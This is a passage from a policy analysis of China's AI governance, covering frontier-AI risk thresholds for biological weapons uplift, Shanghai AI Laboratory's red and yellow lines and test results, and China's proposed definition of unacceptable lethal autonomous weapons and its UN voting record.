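The statutes are firmer but don't address the problem directly. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law gives regulators a basis for later rules but imposes no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* likewise found no new legal requirements in it. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but did not publish an official draft. Scholars have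 written their own drafts, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would require licences for high-risk AI activities. If legislators wanted to adopt the scientists' rule, a licence condition on weapons uplift would be a natural way to do it.

The Biosecurity Law comes closest in substance. It forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, keep or use biological weapons, or to incite, fund or otherwise help others to obtain them. Someone who deliberately set up a chatbot to coach a terrorist would plainly break it. It is much less clear that a company would break it if its general-purpose model gave the same coaching without the company intending it, because assistance in law normally implies some knowledge of what one is assisting. The law therefore applies to the culprit after the fact, while the scientists want the developer to show beforehand that the model will not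 give such help. The law leaves the armed forces' biosecurity activities to separate rules from the Central Military Commission.

### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

In Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed early-warning thresholds below their red lines. By December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, included the same idea under the name "yellow line". Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement.

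In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia turned the idea into a procedure with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sorts models into three zones. Those in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring. Once a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add protective measures and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains. The framework is meant as a model for developers and is not enforced.

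For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". It goes further than the Beijing clause by covering acquisition as well as design, and like that clause it applies regardless of who the user is. But it lacks the word "substantially", so it is even less clear how large an effect has to be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which is based on a workshop, similarly argues that the phrase "meaningful uplift" for biological weapons identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Foreign companies have not agreed on thresholds either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most developers' safety frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but define their risk tiers and thresholds differently.

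Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework sets red lines in four areas: cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate area for chemical weapons, although the laboratory has tested models for chemical risk. It also has none for nuclear or radiological weapons, which the Beijing clause covers.

In November 2026 Concordia and Z.AI (Zhipu), whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement, applied these lines to open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that closer evaluation before release should start at a lower level of ability for open models, because a developer's control over a hosted model reduces some of the danger and an open release ends that control.

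To decide how much lower, Tse and colleagues consider four factors: the setting in which people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights of a model that is good at troubleshooting laboratory work doesn't change its ability, but people can then run it on any computer that is powerful enough, and anyone with access to such a computer could misuse it. Under this approach, the same ability could be acceptable in a hosted model but too dangerous in an open one. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would improve society's ability to withstand the harm without changing the other three factors.

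Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced malicious actors, because running and modifying these models takes considerable computing power and expertise. That is a fair point about today's largest models, but it weakens as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models catch up. A single well-resourced group can also remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

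Support for thresholds among Chinese developers and scientists extends beyond these three organisations. Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing statement, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Its listed experts and contributors include Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report calls for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, "with capability thresholds set in advance". The report states that it represents no institution's position, so it does not commit the companies.

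Such ideas could still enter official standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a state standards group on AI safety. One of its vice-chairs, Wei Kai, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

### What the tests found

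Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first results together with the framework in July 2025. Its researchers tested leading models in seven risk areas and placed each model in a zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line in any area, and that none crossed even a yellow line in cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research.

The results were worse for biological and chemical risk. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone. Many had inadequate safeguards and extensive dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications.

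"Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "crossed" because of the tests the framework prescribes. They include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills in biology. Low scores on both are reassuring, because a model with little knowledge can offer little help. A high score shows that a model can answer test questions, but it doesn't establish that a novice would get further with the model than without it. Measuring that requires a controlled trial with human participants, like the virology studies that the London signatories cited.

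The laboratory published version 1.5 of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), in February 2026. The update covers five areas and adds 17 harder scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks, but it does not cover biological or chemical risk. The laboratory's latest published finding on weapons is therefore still the one from July 2025. Companies have since replaced the models tested then with much stronger ones, so the finding is poor evidence that today's models are below the red line.

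Concordia runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026, it mainly reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform also tracks other dangers, such as loss of control, so this doesn't establish that any model crossed a threshold for biological weapons. But it does make the reassuring part of the 2025 results seem outdated. Concordia builds no models itself, but it helped write the framework and has worked with Z.AI, so its tests are not entirely independent of the developers.

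As of mid-2025, China had no state body that routinely tested models for these risks. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, did not test models itself. Some of its members did, including for whether a model would advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work was sometimes unclear. Without tests that it can require and repeat, a regulator would have to trust developers to report whether their models had crossed even a precisely defined threshold.

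### A joint statement on biosecurity

In February 2026 an American and a Chinese organisation went further on biology than TC260 had. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) had been holding Track II talks on the subject. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) contains seven requests to the international community:

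1. Make it a shared priority to prevent non-state actors from misusing modern bioscience.
2. Join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those at the meeting point of AI and the life sciences.
3. Invest in biosecurity, including technical guardrails that protect AI-enabled biological capabilities from misuse.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and of the customers who place them, in line with each country's laws.
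5. Support experts in writing joint standards for the oversight of dual-use research.
6. Develop national and international frameworks against mirror life.
7. Keep training the next generation of biosecurity leaders.

The fourth request is the most concrete, and the London signatories later made it too. The third, which is the most relevant to the scientists' rule, calls for guardrails but sets no level of ability at which a developer must stop.

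The opening paragraphs and the first request limit the statement to misuse by non-state actors, but the sixth request, on mirror life, has no such limit. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The two organisations agree that such organisms "should never be created", which applies to government laboratories as well as terrorists. This shows that a Chinese arms control body can accept an absolute ban when no state has a use for what is banned.

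CACDA's secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng, signed for the Chinese side. The association, founded in 2001, is formally non-governmental, but foreign specialists usually treat it as semi-official and close to the foreign ministry. It is unlikely to have signed a text that the ministry opposed. The statement is therefore better evidence of official views than a declaration by university scientists would be, but it does not commit the state.

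### A shared aim, or only the convenient part?

One reading is that Beijing wants what the scientists want. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and every new nuclear power or nuclear terrorist would weaken its position. An engineered pathogen would threaten China too. It has renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so a ban on AI help with them, even one that bound its own army, would not prohibit anything it claims a right to do. Its diplomacy also fits this reading. China co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, and the government also raised the risks of AI and dual-use chemicals in its November 2025 arms control white paper.

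On the other reading, the state supports the rule only where it binds others. The people in the Chinese texts are nearly always private or foreign: terrorists in the 2023 Initiative, non-experts in the first TC260 framework, extremists in the second, and non-state actors in the statement with NTI. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an American database of AI policies, classes the first framework as applying primarily to the private sector, not to government. Chinese academics often frame the problem the same way. In the Tsinghua report *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask how governments can prevent non-state actors from misusing AI, both at home and by working together. The report draws on talks held in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue.

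Some of these omissions prove little. TC260 writes standards for civilian products and has no authority over the armed forces, so there is no reason to expect it to restrict them. The World Internet Conference report leaves out military AI because of its research focus, though its writers acknowledge that the subject is important. The joint statement is better evidence, since arms control associations exist to discuss what states do with weapons. But NTI accepted the same limit, and Track II partners naturally begin with what both governments can tolerate, so the limit may reflect American caution as much as Chinese caution.

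The two readings lead to different policies on nuclear weapons. China has a lawful arsenal and laboratories that maintain it. The scientists' clause, read literally, would deny those laboratories AI help with design, but no Chinese text discussed here would do so. The second reading therefore fits the evidence better on nuclear weapons. For biological and chemical weapons, the two readings lead to the same policy on paper, and only inspection of military laboratories could distinguish them. The United States has repeatedly questioned China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which China says it honours, and the convention has no inspectors to settle the dispute.

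Even with private actors, the state has so far been reluctant to make the trade-offs needed to pursue the aim it shares. Version 3.0 makes promoting AI innovation the first priority and seeks to contain risks within it. Chinese companies continue to release powerful open models, and Concordia, analysing the country's new AI export controls in October 2026, concluded that they would not end the practice. If China's regulators feared weapons uplift above all, they would at least require a test for biological risks before each release. They have the power to require this of companies, and they could take the thresholds from a laboratory whose director already chairs a state standards group.

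## Acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons: China's definition tested

On weapons uplift, China's government has issued warnings but no prohibition as definite as the scientists' red line. On autonomous weapons it has proposed a prohibition and defined what it would cover. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), its delegation to the GGE in Geneva suggested that states divide these weapons into two classes, ban the unacceptable ones and regulate the acceptable ones. An unacceptable autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

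- **Lethality.** It has enough lethal payload, and the means, to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination.** Once the operation has started, nobody can end it.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- **Evolution.** It learns on its own from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect.

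Under China's definition, an acceptable autonomous weapon may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control". This means that people can use it in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the basic principles of international humanitarian law, such as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

### How the definition changed

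China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) had no such list. At the time, China doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians and thought they could not judge proportionality. It wanted a binding protocol "to fill the legal gap".

The five traits first appeared in an April 2018 paper, which *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) quotes at length. The 2022 wording is nearly the same. "Indiscriminate effects" became "indiscriminate killing", but the explanation that follows hardly changed, so the new wording seems to make little difference to the meaning.

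In 2018, China used the five traits to define LAWS, so a weapon that lacked even one of them was not a LAWS. In 2022, it used them to define only unacceptable autonomous weapons. It left the definition of LAWS open and added conditions for the weapons that states could keep.

China's proposal for a treaty also disappeared and came back. Kania (2018) noticed in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that China's 2018 paper omitted the protocol it had supported in 2016. Within days, the delegation said it wanted to negotiate one after all, limited to the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The 2022 paper again proposes a legal instrument, this time not limited to use.

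China has also changed how it treats a weapon's ability to tell targets apart. In 2016 it cited doubts about this ability as a reason to worry about autonomous weapons in general. Since 2018 its definition of LAWS has included the inability to distinguish targets, so the ban China wants would not cover a weapon that can tell a tank from a bus. The Chinese military's own dictionary takes nearly the opposite approach. Its 2011 entry, which Kania quotes, describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that does this well would fit the military's description but not the diplomats' 2018 definition of LAWS.

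### All five traits, or only some?

In paragraph 12 of the 2022 paper, China proposes a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics". But in paragraph 11 it introduces the characteristics with the words "include but not limited to". There are two ways to reconcile these phrases.

On the cumulative reading, a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable. "Not limited to" then means that states might add further requirements, and each addition would shrink the class of unacceptable weapons.

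On the open reading, the five traits are examples of what makes a weapon objectionable. Paragraph 12 then covers only the worst cases, which "clearly" carry significant humanitarian risks. A weapon with four of the traits, or with some other bad feature, might also be unacceptable.

China's delegation endorsed the cumulative reading in July 2022. Canada had asked whether the emphasis on lethality would allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. According to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, China replied that the five features must be taken together and none could be singled out. Mako (2026), in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, finds this threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the 2025 sessions. China's *Working paper* (November 2025) contains no new definition either.

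The cumulative reading is therefore the better guide to what China would agree to ban. But because China's paper includes the words "not limited to", its diplomats could accept a wider ban without contradicting it.

### Sixteen combinations

China wants to limit the discussion to lethal weapons, so every weapon considered here is lethal. Each of the other four traits can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations.

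| No human control | Nobody can stop it | Kills indiscriminately | Does not evolve | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| No | No | Yes | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| No | Yes | No | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Yes | No | No | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Yes | No | Yes | Unclassified | Unclassified |
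| Yes | Yes | No | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclassified | Unacceptable |

One combination is clearly unacceptable. Two are clearly acceptable, because the conditions for an acceptable weapon cover control, suspension and IHL but not learning. One could argue that a weapon that learns beyond human expectations is not "reliable", which would leave only one clearly acceptable combination. The remaining 13 combinations fall into neither class.

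Four of the 13 unclassified combinations cannot exist in practice because they pair human control with no way to stop the weapon. Someone who controls a weapon throughout its task can also stop it. That leaves 12 possible combinations, nine of them unclassified.

The combination of traits that China would ban is also odd, because a weapon that kills regardless of its target has little to learn, except perhaps how to move or hide. And the definition makes sense only if "the entire process" of a task starts after activation, since otherwise no weapon that a human switches on could have the autonomy trait.

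The table also understates the gap, because China's conditions for acceptable weapons are not the exact opposites of the traits of unacceptable ones. A weapon has the unacceptable trait only if humans never control it, but an acceptable weapon must always be under human control, so a drone that someone steers for half an hour and then leaves to itself fits neither description.

China's definition has a similar gap on indiscriminate killing. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes an exercise in which 22 experts from governments, universities and other organisations judged imaginary weapons for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They broadly agreed that a weapon that correctly recognises its targets half the time or less would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But such a weapon still tries to pick its targets, so it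 lacks China's trait of killing regardless of target.

China doesn't explain how to treat weapons that fit neither of its two classes, although it writes as if the classes covered everything. States could keep 15 of the 16 combinations if only those defined as unacceptable were ruled out, but just 2 if only those defined as acceptable were allowed.

In the same paper, China warned that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence, which supports the lenient answer. An earlier position paper on military AI, from 2021, gives some support to the strict answer. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that weapon systems "must be under human control", though it asked only for "efforts" to ensure that humans could suspend them at any time.

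The gap may be deliberate. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) identifies the strategic use of ambiguity as one of three defining principles in China's debate on the subject. However, loose drafting could also explain the gap.

### Six weapons

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area, looks for something that matches a stored profile and dives into it. Suppose an operator watches its video and can recall it until the final dive. If this supervision counts as control, the munition is acceptable, provided it complies with IHL. Mako thinks China's position fits this kind of supervision better than a requirement that a human approve every strike.

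China proposes no separate rule on whom an autonomous weapon may attack, so the limits on targets come mostly from its condition on IHL. In the SIPRI exercise, all the participants rejected a munition meant to identify civilians taking part in the fighting by the weapons they carried and their "offensive posture". Under China's paper, that munition's acceptability would depend on whether anyone could use it in compliance with the rule of distinction.

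Now suppose that enemy jamming cuts the link and the drone completes its attack alone. It is no longer in the acceptable class, because nobody can suspend it. But it doesn't fall into the unacceptable class either, because it attacks only targets that match its profile and doesn't learn.

A very common reason for wanting autonomy is that the weapon can keep operating after it loses its link. Bruun counts resistance to jamming among the main military advantages of autonomous weapons, and China gives less dependence on humans and better survival on the battlefield as purposes of autonomy. Most of the SIPRI participants tolerated a munition that hunted enemy tanks for two hours without a link, as long as no civilians were in the area. A manufacturer could keep the drone acceptable by programming it to break off when it loses contact, but any enemy with a jammer could then defeat it.

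A swarm of 50 drones that divide targets among themselves, under one operator who can recall them all, is acceptable under the wording of China's definition. But nobody can follow 50 attacks at once, so the operator can stop an attack but won't know when to do so. If two of the drones lose their link, it is also unclear whether to judge the swarm as a whole or each drone separately.

If the swarm also kept learning to recognise new targets during the mission, it would have the evolution trait but would still not be unacceptable under China's definition, because someone could recall it. Nearly all the SIPRI participants would have banned a weapon that kept learning about targets after activation, whatever its other features, because its users could no longer anticipate what it would do.

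Armed forces have used anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, since the 1960s. Once a crew has fired a typical one, nobody can control it or call it back. But it is selective and doesn't learn, so under China's definition it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. If the crew fired it at a particular radar, it is arguably not an autonomous weapon at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already defined. That exclusion doesn't cover a missile that searches an area for any matching radar, because it selects its own target.

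Many warships carry a fast-firing gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles, because a human would often react too slowly. The gun is acceptable under China's definition because the crew switches it on, supervises it and can switch it off. China would in any case like the GGE to treat defensive weapons separately from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment separately from those aimed at people.

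Even here, human control can be weak. Bode and colleagues point to studies of air defence systems in which operators had less and less to do but needed to understand more and more, and note that operators often have little time to veto an attack. A sailor who can switch off the gun may still act too late to stop a burst that should not be fired.

The anti-personnel landmine is the oldest of the six weapons and the most awkward for China's definition. The ICRC regards mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a sensor sets them off without any further human decision. An ordinary mine has four of the definition's five traits: it is lethal, nobody controls it, nobody can deactivate it remotely, and it indiscriminately kills whoever steps on it. It lacks only evolution, because it is too simple to learn, and so it falls outside the unacceptable class.

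China did not write its paper to address mines, since the GGE deals with emerging technologies and a separate CCW protocol, to which China is a party, already restricts mines. But the reasoning that exempts mines would also exempt any new weapon with fixed programming, however indiscriminate.

### A ban on weapons that nobody wants?

The main objection to China's proposal is that it would forbid almost nothing. Indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, and no army wants a weapon it cannot stop.

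The legal half of this objection is right. IHL already prohibits weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective, as the ICRC stresses. A weapon must kill indiscriminately to fall under China's ban, so the ban would not outlaw any weapon that is lawful today.

Armies use shells and missiles that they cannot call back, so the lack of an off switch does not by itself deter them. But a shell lands within minutes, roughly where someone aimed it. A weapon that nobody could stop, that killed indiscriminately and that kept changing unpredictably would threaten the army that launched it as much as the enemy. Kania thinks China's military, with its culture of centralised command, is unlikely to deploy such a weapon.

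A state that wanted a weapon close to the one China's definition describes could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. Kania pointed out that under the 2018 version, a failsafe, a limited human role or some ability to tell targets apart would each take a weapon outside the definition. Bode and colleagues accordingly call the threshold "extremely high", and Mako describes a "remarkably narrow line".

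Banning even a nearly empty class of weapons has some merit. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons does not name specific weapons, and each state decides in its own review whether a new weapon breaks the rule. China complained in 2016 that these reviews differ from state to state and do not bind anyone. A treaty could settle some cases in advance and prohibit states from developing the weapons as well as using them.

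But this argument supports a treaty better than it supports China's definition. Anyone accusing a state of breaking China's ban would have to prove that the weapon had all five traits, whereas under existing law it is enough to prove that the weapon is indiscriminate. A narrow ban might also implicitly legitimise every autonomous weapon it doesn't cover, including fully autonomous ones, as Kania warned.

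### China's reasons

China first argues that general prohibitions could weaken a country's legitimate defences for no benefit. An attack has several stages, from observing the battlefield to deciding and acting, and it says autonomy at some of these stages need not make a weapon indiscriminate. An unarmed reconnaissance drone, for example, raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is.

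That is a good reason not to ban all autonomy, but it doesn't justify requiring all five traits together. A ban could cover only weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, which would still allow the reconnaissance drone.

The second argument is that the technology is dual-use. The software that lets a drone recognise a vehicle is much the same in civilian and military products, and China fears that broad restrictions would also affect the peaceful ones. A ban on particular weapons need not affect peaceful products. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a large civilian industry, but it prohibits certain uses of chemicals rather than the chemicals themselves.

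China's third, more practical argument is that a wider discussion will produce more disagreements and make any result harder to reach. This is a serious point in a forum where one objection can block a decision, and a narrow ban that the major military powers joined might achieve more than a broad one they ignored. However, in 2022 Russia rejected the need for any new rules, so even China's narrow version lacked consensus.

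China's proposal also has a precedent in the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a pre-emptive ban that was similarly narrow. States gave up lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but kept those that measure distances or guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

As a model for China's definition, the protocol has three weaknesses:

- **Its test is simpler.** It asks about one design purpose. China's definition has five parts, and China itself asks for more specific criteria for two of them, autonomy and evolution.
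- **It cost states something.** China and the United States, among others, had developed lasers capable of blinding soldiers. No state is known to have a weapon with all five of China's traits.
- **It bans a weapon that need not kill.** China argues that discussing non-lethal weapons would go against the CCW's purpose, but the protocol it wants to imitate concerns a weapon that blinds people.

Analysts also see motives that China does not state. Bode and colleagues think China's concern is mainly geopolitical. In their view, Beijing fears that technologically stronger states, above all the United States, will exploit these weapons, and a ban could keep those states in check. Kania suggests that China may want to pressure democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. These explanations are plausible but only partly fit China's narrow definition, because a ban that forbids almost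 nothing would hardly restrain the United States, though supporting one might still embarrass it.

### The Red Cross line

The ICRC also wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Before a security forum in Beijing in October 2023, its *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* described "parallels" with China's two classes. The two proposals are similar in structure but very different in content, and the ICRC was writing for a Chinese audience whose support it hoped to win.

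Since May 2021 the ICRC has recommended two prohibitions, either of which is enough to rule a weapon out. One covers unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other covers autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would allow the rest only under restrictions:

- They should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars.
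- They should operate for a limited time, over a limited area and on a limited scale.
- No civilians or civilian objects should be present.
- A human should supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

In its 2026 paper the ICRC adds that some weapons may need to destroy or disable themselves.

| Weapon | China's 2022 paper | ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Recallable loitering munition | Acceptable if it complies with IHL | Banned if it targets people; otherwise restricted |
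| Drone that attacks after losing its link | Unclassified | Not an autonomous weapon if the operator had already chosen the target; otherwise banned against people and restricted against objects |
| Swarm with one operator | Acceptable on paper | Banned if it is unpredictable or targets people; otherwise restricted |
| Anti-radiation missile | Unclassified | Restricted if it searches for a radar itself |
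| Defensive gun against missiles | Acceptable | Restricted |
| Anti-personnel mine | Unclassified | Banned |

The ICRC's main argument is that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of the strike, so they must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. This is feasible when the target is a warship at sea, which remains a military objective for as long as the weapon is active. It is much harder when the target is a soldier, who may be wounded or try to surrender after the launch and so become protected.

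This line has critics. The SIPRI participants split evenly over a munition that would search for enemy soldiers in trenches for up to 20 minutes. Those who found the munition acceptable argued that the law allows some delay between a commander's judgement and the strike if the time and area are tightly limited. The United States has objected to keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether, arguing that a precise weapon with a small warhead might harm fewer of them than the alternative.

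The word "unpredictable" is also imprecise. In one SIPRI scenario, machine learning raised a munition's accuracy from 85 to 95 percent but made its behaviour harder to foresee. About half the participants would have ruled out the munition for that reason alone, even though it would hit the wrong target less often.

The ICRC's criteria are therefore open to dispute in borderline cases, but they classify nearly every weapon. They would also require armies to give up some weapons they want.

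### Other two-tier proposals

Several groups of states submitted their own proposals in 2022. Anand and Puscas (2023) compare them in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The groups all agree that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but they disagree about what else to ban.

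Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whether or not those weapons are also unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to evolve. A draft protocol from Argentina, the Philippines and six other states goes further and would ban any autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish between civilians, active combatants, and combatants who are wounded or surrendering. A mine that kills whoever steps on it cannot make these distinctions.

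The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed principles and good practices without new binding rules. China's proposal is more ambitious in legal form than theirs because it calls for a treaty. But the six countries also hold that states should not develop a weapon that could never comply with IHL, a category that covers more weapons than China's five traits do.

China's conditions for the weapons that states would keep are among the strictest on paper. France and Germany listed a communication link and the ability to deactivate a weapon as possible safeguards, "unless technically not feasible". Canada argued in July 2022 that human control does not always have to mean control in real time. But China requires that humans be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, and the drone that has lost its link does not meet that requirement.

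If this condition were binding, it would restrict armies far more than the ban on weapons with all five traits. But China proposes a legal instrument only for the ban. For acceptable weapons, it wants each country to "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" according to its national situation. Under China's proposal, only an army's own government would decide whether the army could keep flying drones that attack after losing their link.

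## China's record in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

China has supported a treaty against some autonomous weapons since 2016. But it has abstained when other states voted to move towards negotiating one, and in November 2026 it accepted an outcome in Geneva that commits no state to a treaty. Critics conclude that China backs a ban only while there is little prospect of one. A more charitable explanation is that China wants a treaty only if the other military powers join it.

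### Ten years of support for a treaty

At the CCW's review conference in December 2016, China supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, arguing in part that such weapons would make wars cheaper to fight and therefore more frequent. It asked states to be cautious in using LAWS until they found a solution. It also proposed that states first agree on the definition and scope of LAWS, because everything else depends on them, and it has kept to that order of work ever since.

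In April 2018, China proposed a protocol that would ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. Under such a protocol, an army could build and stockpile these weapons without breaking the rules until it used them, so its rivals would have good reason to build their own. The protocol on blinding lasers also does not ban development or production, but it bans transfers as well as use, so China's proposal was narrower.

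At the next review conference, in December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI in general. The South China Morning Post reported that he asked countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons, and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". This appeal would be hard to turn into a treaty because it doesn't identify any weapon that a state would have to give up. It is mainly about the balance of power. Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, repeated the warning about superiority at the UN in October 2026, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

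By October 2024, China's support for a legal instrument depended on timing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) called it necessary to reach a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". A year later, the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiating one "when the conditions are mature", and said states should first seek consensus on a working characterisation of LAWS and on the scope of regulation. China did not explain how to judge whether conditions were mature, or whether agreement on these two points would be enough.

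In November 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years and submitted a working paper to the CCW's annual meeting. In the working paper (China, 2025), the government supported further GGE discussions "in accordance with its mandate" and hoped for substantive progress as soon as possible. It did not mention a binding instrument, which its diplomats had supported in New York a month earlier. The omission may mean little, because the working paper is short and much of it is about clearing landmines.

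### Four votes in New York

Austria and a changing group of co-sponsors have brought a resolution on LAWS to the UN every year since 2023. The full General Assembly adopted the first three, and its First Committee approved the fourth on 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report from the secretary-general on states' views |
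| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Two days of consultations in New York |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | That CCW parties complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That CCW parties move on to negotiating an instrument |

China did not vote against any of these resolutions and abstained on at least three, in 2023, 2025 and 2026. According to Bruun and colleagues, the other countries that abstained in 2025 were Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, and its switch made China's abstention look more moderate.

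China abstained in 2025 even though the resolution asked for little that it had not already accepted. The resolution left the work to the CCW, relied on the GGE's existing mandate and did not require a binding instrument. The most likely obstacle was the phrase "with a view to future negotiations". In its October 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said that states should agree on characterisation and scope before any negotiation, and they had not yet done so. This explanation is an inference, because the statement was about conventional weapons in general and did not explain the vote.

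China may also have disliked the encouragement of "further exchanges" if it feared they would take place outside the CCW. But it took part in the consultations the Assembly held in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists China among the first speakers.

The 2026 resolution was harder to reconcile with a policy of waiting because its sponsors asked the CCW parties to start negotiating. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it. China abstained again. By then the GGE had agreed on a characterisation of LAWS, so states had met one of the two conditions China had named a year earlier.

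### "Lethal", human control and the choice of forum

In the GGE's drafting sessions, China was one of a few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Israel, Russia and the United States also wanted to keep it because it is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to delete it. As Bruun and colleagues explain, these states argued that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and is not a property of the weapon. They also feared that the word would create a loophole for autonomous weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing anyone.

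The second argument is stronger. An autonomous weapon that blinds or maims might escape rules that apply only to lethal systems, even though people on the battlefield have much the same interest in avoiding either kind of weapon. The Red Cross suggested keeping the word "lethal" but making clear that a weapon does not fall outside the characterisation merely because someone can use it without killing anyone. Israel and the United States initially supported this compromise.

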